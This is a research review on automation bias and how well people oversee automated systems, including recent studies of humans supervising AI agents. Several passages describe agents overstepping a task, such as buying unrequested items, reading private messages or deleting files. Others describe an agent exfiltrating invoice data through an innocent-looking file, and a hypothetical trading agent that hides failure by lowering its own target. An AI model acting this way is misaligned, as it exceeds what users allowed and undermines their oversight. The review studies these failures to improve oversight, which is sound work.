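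Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, separated four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. In their experiment, thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which differed mainly in who made the decision. The automation failed several times. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reproduces a ten-level version of the scale. At "batch processing", for example, the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer only carries it out.

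People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked. After it failed, those who had given up this part of the task recovered less well. Relying on a computer to carry out actions can therefore leave an overseer unprepared to take over, even if the overseer makes all the decisions and the computer has almost no discretion.

Automating the selection of options, by contrast, reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. The gain in situation awareness seems to conflict with the navigation experiment, in which people understood less when the system decided for them. One possible explanation is that people with fewer choices to make in a busy control task have more time to follow what is happening.

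Performance was worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This supports the prediction from economic theory that a person working with a machine can do worse than the person alone. The economists expected reduced effort to be the cause, but this experiment did not isolate its effect.

### Missed problems and bad advice

Automation bias can lead to an *omission error*, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or a *commission error*, when they follow the machine's advice without checking it or despite evidence that it is wrong.

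Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong advice about another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

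| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the six events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Times the student followed the six pieces of wrong advice | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with about 3% for students without it. Only one student with the aid resisted all six pieces of wrong advice, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

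The students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so too much trust in it does not seem to explain these errors. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its advice by a similar amount. The aid also did not free them to do the other work better. Their tracking did not improve significantly, and they found the experiment just as difficult.

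Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At the same rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would have made their overall performance worse than having no aid.

That calculation counts all errors equally. If an error on one of the aid's 12 failures had been about twice as harmful as an error on any other event, the students would have been slightly better off without the aid. An agent that chooses how much to risk could create this situation by being right about many small trades and wrong about a large one.

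### How rarity raises misses

Reliable machines rarely fail, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if searching is their only task. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

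When failures become rarer, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. In 1,000 images, a miss rate of 7% would leave 35 of 500 tools undetected, while a miss rate of 30% would leave 3 of 10. Making the tools 50 times rarer still cuts the number missed about 12-fold. A falling hit rate therefore doesn't show that a more reliable agent has made its owner worse off, unless the remaining failures also do more harm.

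The effect is stronger for even rarer items. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, as well as how often any illegal item did. An overseer who stays alert to an agent's common mistakes might therefore still miss a kind they have almost never seen.

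When targets are rare, the false alarm rate usually falls along with the hit rate. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual interpretation that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and also stop searching sooner. A stricter threshold alone would leave d' unchanged, but stopping sooner would lower it, just as reading only some of the proposals lowers an overseer's d'.

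People miss some rare targets because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who get used to answering "nothing there" often press the key too soon, and that they catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in a more difficult baggage search, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button might therefore help an owner who approves a trade too quickly, but it would not help one who never noticed a problem.

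### When a miss counts as complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experimenters had inferred complacency from missed failures without working out how often people ought to have looked. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so they will miss some brief events even if they divide their attention as well as possible. A miss therefore does not prove that they looked too seldom.

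In the flight simulation, a fault stayed visible for ten seconds if nobody corrected it. Suppose a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises every fault they see. They would catch a third of the faults by looking every 30 seconds and 83% by looking every 12 seconds. These figures are close to the detection rates with constant and variable reliability, respectively.

In a ten-minute block with two failures, a person who looks every 30 seconds makes 20 glances and catches an average of 0.67 failures, while one who looks every 12 seconds makes 50 glances and catches 1.67. Whether catching one more failure is worth 30 extra glances depends on how much each glance disrupts the other tasks and how bad a missed failure is. Participants were not told how much weight to give either, so nobody could conclude from the detection rates alone that they had looked too little.

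Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management. If the people who caught more failures did so by looking more often, the extra glances did not measurably worsen their performance on those two tasks. That suggests that the people whose computer had constant reliability could have caught more failures with little harm to their other work, although a small effect could have gone undetected with 24 participants.

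In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard by modeling the best sampling strategy. They applied the model to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others but had become more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so the researchers concluded that it was not a good explanation for the poor performance.

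Parasuraman and Manzey answered this criticism in their 2010 review. They treated complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention between automated and manual tasks, which researchers can measure directly by recording what people look at or which information they open. Metzger and Parasuraman, for example, found that when an automated aid failed to report a conflict, the air traffic controllers who missed it had looked less at the radar display. Parasuraman and Manzey's account also explains why the effect vanished when monitoring was the only task, since no other task drew attention away from the gauges.

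Measurements of attention are much better evidence than misses of whether people looked too little, but they don't settle the question, because the answer depends on how much attention the machine needed. Researchers need the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for to judge that, and one way to set it is the rule that compares the time and effort a check takes with the loss it prevents.

Alberdi (2009) raises a related objection to the word "over-reliance", which can lead organisations to retrain people when the cause lies elsewhere. When an alerting system is silent, its user learns something. Suppose that 1% of an agent's trades are bad and a monitoring program flags 94% of those, with no false alarms. The chance that an unflagged trade is bad is then about 0.06%. An owner who pays less attention to unflagged trades is responding sensibly to the program but will still miss some bad ones.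 To catch those, the owner needs a better program or another check rather than a warning about complacency.

### How far the results apply to AI agents

These experiments varied how reliable a machine was and how much of the work it did, but not how much freedom it had to decide its own goals or stakes. The gauges had a fixed normal position, and the machine could not redefine what counted as a fault or make missing one more serious. The results are therefore evidence about whether people watch less well as a machine does more, but only weak evidence about the effect of discretion.

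The human weaknesses in these experiments are likely to carry over to people overseeing agents, because they do not depend on the kind of machine people watch. An owner who approves an agent's trades between emails has competing tasks, sees few bad trades and receives a recommendation with each trade. The participants were often students with little to lose, but the results are still relevant to people with more at stake, since radar crews over the Bay of Biscay missed submarines that could sink Allied ships.

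The ten-second time limit applies only to some kinds of oversight. An observer with an emergency off-switch may look too late to stop a bad trade, much as the participants looked too late to see a fault. An approver has no such limit, because the trade waits until they respond. Approvers can still follow bad advice or decide too quickly, so the experiments by Skitka and Wolfe match their job more closely than the gauge-monitoring task does.

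The good results from single-task monitoring are less reassuring when an agent has discretion over its goals. Participants who only had to watch the gauges did well partly because they knew exactly what a fault looked like. An owner who watched a trading account all day could still miss a failure the agent had hidden by lowering its profit target, unless the owner also tracked the target.

The checking rule recommends more checking when an agent with stake discretion raises the possible loss, even if failures remain just as rare. None of these experiments tested whether people do this. If people respond mainly to how often they find something wrong, as the experiments on rarity suggest, the owner of an agent with a long record of good $100 trades could check a $5,000 trade no more carefully than the rest.

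## Pooled studies and the dispute over whether more automation makes failures worse

Results from small laboratory experiments differ on how much automation people can use and still take over well. Endsley and Kiris found that intermediate levels impaired takeover less than full automation did, while Endsley and Kaber found that the effect depended on which function the computer performed. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments and concluded that more automation helps people more while it works and hurts them more when it fails. Researchers still dispute whether this holds for experts doing realistic work.

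### How the 2014 analysis worked

Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as air traffic control, process control and directing drones. The experiments had no common scale for the amount of automation, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each one. They ranked manual work 0 and automated conditions from 1 upwards, according to the stage and level of automation.

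They ranked the results too, because few of the original papers reported how large their effects were. Two conditions tied in rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

For each experiment, they then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every pair of conditions:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in results)

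Suppose an experiment compares three trading assistants. The first highlights cheap shares, the second recommends one to buy, and the third buys it unless the owner objects. When the assistant breaks down, people who had the third one do significantly worse than the other two groups, which do about equally well. Of the three pairs of assistants, two show worse results with more automation and one is a tie, so τ is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.82. It would be −1 if results got significantly worse at every step, and about 0 if there were no consistent trend.

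Onnasch and colleagues averaged these values across experiments, giving each experiment equal weight.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Side tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Side tasks after the automation breaks down | 3 | 0 | – |
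| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit while the automation works is the best supported of these results, with a positive trend in 12 of 16 experiments. After a breakdown, people did worse with more automation in five of nine experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of 11 experiments and rose in two. The p-values also come from one-tailed tests, which consider only an effect in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them, and only the benefit on the main task would then pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

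The averages measure how consistent a trend is but not how large. In the example, τ would be −0.82 whether the third group lost $10 more than the others or $1,000 more. A designer therefore can't use them to decide whether extra automation is worth its risk. If a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks, the harm that extra automation adds in a failure would have to be about 1,000 times the benefit it adds in a normal task to cancel out the overall benefit.

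Ranking the results also hides effects in small experiments. When an experiment has too few participants for a real difference to reach statistical significance, the difference counts as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated some trends for this reason.

### Tall trees and the step from information to decisions

Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, comparing the failure of a more automated system to the fall of a taller tree, which lands harder. According to slides published by NASA, the consequences are worst at the first failure, before people have learned that the automation can fail.

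Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that brought benefits without making people less able to take over. This goes against the earlier advice that a medium level is best. But they thought this ability fell most sharply when the machine starts to select actions instead of only gathering and analysing information. In the trading example, this is the step from highlighting cheap shares to recommending one. They attribute the drop to people understanding a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it.

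To test this, they looked separately at the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of that line. The average τ for normal performance rose from +0.51 to +0.68, and that for performance after a breakdown fell from −0.34 to −0.90.

The second figure is large but rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey had co-written both. The team also checked several other possible influences, including training, expertise, the number of tasks and the type of display, and none made a clear difference. Checking more influences makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. The explanation also fits poorly with Endsley and Kaber's experiment, in which people's situation awareness improved when the computer selected the option. It is reasonable to expect trouble when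 automation moves from providing information to making decisions, but the pooled data are weak evidence that the trouble begins there.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Of the other four, two used military participants, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and found almost no sign of the trade-off. They argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from a task students can learn in a few hours do not predict how a trained crew will run a power plant.

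However, the four experiments are weak evidence against the trade-off and mainly show that researchers had hardly studied experts. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown. One of the military experiments had six participants, and the other had three in each condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a real workplace has a single degree of automation. A plant contains many automatic devices that switch on and off independently, including controllers, safety interlocks and programmed sequences. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe trying to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from records of what these devices did. Different formulas could put the scenarios in almost any order. Several airlines had a similar problem after defining fixed levels of automation for their pilots, who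 could combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways. The airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their main experiment. Eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control-room simulator at the Halden research project in Norway, apparently in 2002. A computer system helped them follow operating procedures. Each crew completed four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures.

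Every scenario had three parts:

1. **A routine test.** The crew spent about 30 minutes opening and closing valves that relieve pressure in the plant. One valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak.
2. **A disturbance.** A fault elsewhere, such as a leak or a failed pump, made the plant use the pressure relief system. The crew had to close the blocking valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.
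3. **A reactor shutdown.** The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again and exposed the same fault.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on how fast the crews responded, how well they handled the fault or how heavy they found the workload. Their situation awareness scores rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in those scores, a large effect.

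With more automation, however, the operators rated their cooperation with the system as worse and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered.

An earlier experiment in a French simulator gave a similar result. Automated procedures made normal work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after failures. However, most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone and did not have to use the automated system.

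### Whether the nuclear experiment was a proper test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), made five objections. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

- **The wrong thing failed.** A valve in the plant broke, while the procedure system itself kept working. A system that helps people manage faults, and does not fail, might well improve their handling of a broken valve.
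- **The awareness measure was unsuitable.** After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- **The operators' ratings deserved more weight.** They were the most direct evidence on the question, and they agreed with the lumberjack effect.
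- **Eight crews may be too few.** Such a small experiment could miss a real difference in performance.
- **There was no measure of normal performance.** A trade-off has two sides, and the experiment measured only one.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion. To address the sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They estimated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed (its statistical power). The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This considerably weakens the fourth objection, although a smaller effect could still exist.

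They also rejected the first objection. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they use three aviation safety events to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. Automation can do what its designers intended and still leave the crew in trouble, for example when a faulty sensor feeds it false readings. The stuck valve was this sort of failure from the crew's point of view, because the automated procedure stopped and they had to deal with the problem themselves.

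The first objection is still partly right, because the experiment does not show what happens when the procedure system gives wrong instructions. The pooled figure for performance after a failure doesn't show this either, since it comes from complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. The difference matters a great deal for overseeing AI agents. The owner of a trading agent knows there is a problem if the agent stops because the exchange has rejected its orders, but gets no such warning if it buys the wrong share. Neither the nuclear experiment nor the pooled figure measures how well people cope with errors that come without warning.

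The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. Operators answered questions after the scenario had ended, when they might have worked out what had happened, so the measure may have missed confusion at the critical moment. Jamieson and Skraaning chose it partly to avoid interrupting the crews, which is sensible, but it still does not measure awareness during the fault. Onnasch and colleagues also used loose measures. They counted missed problems and wrongly followed advice as signs of lost awareness, so their figure cannot show that lost awareness causes such errors.

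The nuclear experiment did not measure normal performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. It could still test the half that matters most for safety, whether more automation makes failures worse, and it found no such harm. Each crew faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so only the first could have fully surprised them. Jamieson and Skraaning report that crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution.

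Other nuclear research does not settle the dispute. In Tao's experiments on emergency procedures, more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at the US nuclear regulator's test facility, found that students can stand in for experts when researchers look for safety problems related to workload. This is a reason not to dismiss all experiments on students, but workload is only one part of the dispute.

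Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the 2014 analysis provides little evidence about experts, and that trained crews can sometimes work with more automation without handling a fault measurably worse. They have not shown that the trade-off disappears in complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. A better test would give experts a support system that is sometimes right, sometimes gives wrong advice and sometimes fails outright, and would measure their performance in each case.

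### Drivers who supervise their cars

Studies of partially automated cars offer evidence from a larger group of people doing a real task. These cars steer and control their own speed in some conditions, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

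Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do something else, such as use a phone, when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly from when they drove manually. This suggests that people can watch a machine less without finding the job easier, perhaps because supervising it also takes effort.

The result for workload averages over studies that disagree. Some found that automation lowered workload, some found that it raised workload, and many found no difference. They disagree partly because researchers measure workload in ways that can conflict even within one study. Stapel and colleagues tested 16 drivers, who rated their workload as lower with the automation on but responded more slowly to a test signal. Researchers usually take slower responses as a sign of higher workload, but have also taken them as a sign of lower workload, on the theory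 that drivers with too little to do become less alert.

The length of the drive may also explain some of the conflict. In one study of 71 drivers, response times were similar overall with and without automation, but they increased more quickly over time when the automation was on. In a simulator study of 48 people, the automated group became slower to respond after 40 minutes. Both results resemble the vigilance decrement. In a third study, however, responses got quicker over time, and only when the automation was on.

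Studies of where drivers look also disagree. Gaspar and Carney followed ten drivers and found that they glanced at the car's screens for longer with automation, but that the average total time with eyes off the road did not increase. Dunn and colleagues observed two groups for at least a year. When the automation was on, drivers in the group of 30 looked away more and did more tasks with their eyes or hands, but the group of 120 showed neither increase.

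Two of the studies found that drivers who were used to partial automation did more side tasks while it was on. Experience with the system may be the reason, which would fit the laboratory finding that people monitor a reliable machine less well as they get used to it. But people who like doing other things while they drive may also be more likely to use automation.

Vasta and Biondi measured drivers' attention but not how drivers coped when the car made a mistake. They left out studies that looked only at takeovers, which earlier meta-analyses had covered. Their results therefore support one step in the lumberjack argument, that people attend less when a machine does more, but do not show how much harm follows. Looking at a screen for a second may do no harm on an empty motorway but could be fatal if the car misses a stopped lorry.

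### What the pooled studies leave out

Together, these analyses support a trade-off in laboratory tasks, but its size is unknown and the evidence for the harm is weaker than for the benefit. For experts, the harm could be smaller, or absent in some kinds of work, but there are too few suitable experiments to tell. The evidence that drivers look away more is broader, but it compares driving with and without automation rather than different degrees of automation.

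Neither the pooled studies nor the individual laboratory experiments varied how freely a machine could choose its own goals or stakes. If Onnasch and colleagues are right that people stay informed by choosing actions themselves, choosing goals might also keep them informed. An owner who sets a profit target each month has a reason to learn how the account is doing, and may lose that reason once the agent sets the target. To test this, an experimenter could have the agent select and place every trade in both conditions, and vary only whether the owner or the agent sets the target. Owners who had not set the target might be slower to notice that the agent had changed it.

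## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

A person overseeing a language-model agent has to judge whether each new action fits what they asked for, which may depend on something the agent did ten steps earlier. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how well people do this. Participants let through a large share of the agents' bad actions, often after the agent had stopped to ask them, and many felt confident or in control as they did.

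### Three ways of giving permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an assistant that handles email, travel and shopping. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised the same simulated day of 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

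One group allowed or denied every action. A second group reviewed only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, because a language model had already approved the other eight, which were harmless. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

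| Who decides | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| The person, for actions the model passes on | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules the person wrote, then the person | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After adjustment for differences between actions, the standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

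The rules blocked so few overreach actions because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%). These rules sent 199 of the 245 overreach actions to participants, who approved 133 of them (67%). Of the other 46, "never" rules blocked 31 and "automatic" rules let 15 through. Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead when asked about them.

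Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose to be asked and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Choosing to be asked was reasonable, since they could not have known in advance that the category would contain no useful actions, but their approval of most of the requests still needs explaining.

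The people most likely to refuse may have already written "never" and so seen no prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. That can't explain the lower blocking rate, which already counts the actions that "never" rules stopped. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason either, since these participants took about 9 seconds per prompt and those who approved every action took about 8. People who had asked to be consulted may have taken each prompt as a sign that their rules were working, but this is a guess, since Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

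Another limitation is that Yan did not assign all participants at random. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the randomly assigned participants, the gap between the standing-rules and per-action approval groups was 25 points. The extra recruitment therefore doesn't seem to have produced the result, although only 16 people with standing rules remained in that analysis.

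Those 16 also seem to have been more lenient in general, rather than much worse at telling overreach from necessary actions. Per-action approval stopped 59.6% of overreach and 5.9% of necessary actions, which gives a d' of about 1.8. For the 16, the figures were roughly 35% and 2%, which gives a d' of about 1.6. With model review, the person and the model together had a d' of about 2.0. Model review let slightly more overreach through than per-action approval, but it obstructed less necessary work and used little more than half as many prompts. However, the model was an excellent filter. It passed every case of overreach on to the participants, so all the overreach that went through in that group did so because they approved it.

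Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by what the task required, and people can welcome help they did not ask for. In the first two groups, 67 of 78 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, probably because they saw no harm in it. Even excluding that action, people approved 32% of the overreach they saw under per-action approval, 40% under model review and 61% under standing rules. Before the simulation, participants answered questions about similar actions. Those in the standing-rules group later approved 24 of 56 requests of a kind they had said the assistant should never carry out. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details.

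A "never" rule would be less reliable outside the experiment, because software would have to categorise each action. The participants' rules used categories that Yan had assigned by hand. When a language model assigned the categories in a separate test, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

### Code that looks finished

Approvers in Yan's experiment judged one described action at a time. Judging finished work is harder, because the agent may have made many decisions that the overseer never saw. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the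 checks missed. The researchers had told participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, or 79%, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. From the recordings, the researchers worked out where each failure occurred:

| Where the participant's checking broke down | Tasks |
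|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and neither might a sensible test with a cancelled charge.

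Complacency explains few of these failures. Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so nearly all of them would have looked diligent in a log of their activity. But they often looked in places where the defect could not show up. Some asked the agent to check its own work, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong with it.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, though only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support Bainbridge's argument that an overseer needs to understand the work, which is a problem for anyone who uses an agent to write code they could not have written themselves.

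Participants' confidence was a poor guide to success, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Of those who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, most said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. But they gave these ratings after each task, and finding a defect may make people feel that they were thorough. Participants also spent almost twice as long on the tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went to the repair.

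The tasks came in two rounds of three, and after the first round participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. The feedback seems to have improved their work but barely changed their average confidence, which went from 4.17 to 4.09.

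Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. When a silent defect came in the task right after the failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The researchers suggest that people check more closely after a failure, and that a single success is enough to undo this.

This would be important if true, but the evidence is very limited. The 9% comes from only six people. Fading alertness alone also doesn't explain a rate that low. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if their alertness had simply faded, they should have returned to about that rate. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap between 50% and 9% remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but with so few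 people, one or two poor performers could account for much of it.

### What an approval prompt shows

Asking a person to approve each action works only if they can see what makes an action bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes requests that don't show this. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the request is bad only because of where the file's contents came from.

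Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, of which six broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

- a short description of the action;
- the same, with the exact details of the action;
- the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in time order;
- the same facts as in the full log, arranged around a statement of the action's combined effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

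The last display linked its statement to the evidence but left the volunteer to judge whether the action broke the instructions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d' | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| Consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 s |

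The values of d' follow from the approval rates. With the short description, volunteers stopped 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of safe ones:

d' = z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26

With the consequences display, they stopped 75.8% and 14.2%:

d' = z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.701 + 1.073 ≈ 1.77

Volunteers who saw the consequences were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, but they were also more suspicious of every request. With a d' of 1.26, the volunteers with the short description would have stopped about 57% of unsafe requests if they had been suspicious enough to block 14.2% of safe ones. By this estimate, about 12 points of the 31-point rise in the hit rate came from a stricter threshold and about 19 from better discrimination.

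These estimates are rough. Each display had only 120 unsafe and 120 safe decisions, which gives the rise in d' a standard error of about 0.28 even if every decision were independent. The true rise could be anywhere from about zero to about one. But the fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 24% is much too large to be due to chance.

Most of that fall came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it around consequences is uncertain. Compared with the full log, the consequences display reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also saved about five seconds per decision. It made no difference for requests that were bad because of a chain of several earlier steps; volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. People most need help with these requests, and one sentence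 may be too short to explain them.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In real use, a monitoring program would have to trace where each file came from, and the one Hossain and colleagues built detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. When a program misses a violation, the person may take the lack of a warning as reassurance, as the students in Skitka's experiment seem to have done.

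### Feeling in control

Better displays can also make people more confident when they are wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the participants who encountered this error noticed it.

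The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest that the type of summary also mattered. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the agent's steps but not whether it carried them out properly.

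In the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the agent's usual log, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged four answers with the usual log and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Usual log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
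| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants rejected two correct answers with the usual log and none with the new display. They also became more confident, most of all when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green ticks caused this, because a requirement was ticked whenever the agent had recorded it as complete, even if it wasn't. All of these differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants.

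Conversely, people overseeing an agent can notice less and still get better results. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied manipulative website designs, such as a box that is already ticked to share the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing eight others, which they could stop at any point. Participants avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. For the pre-ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% alone to 80% with the agent.

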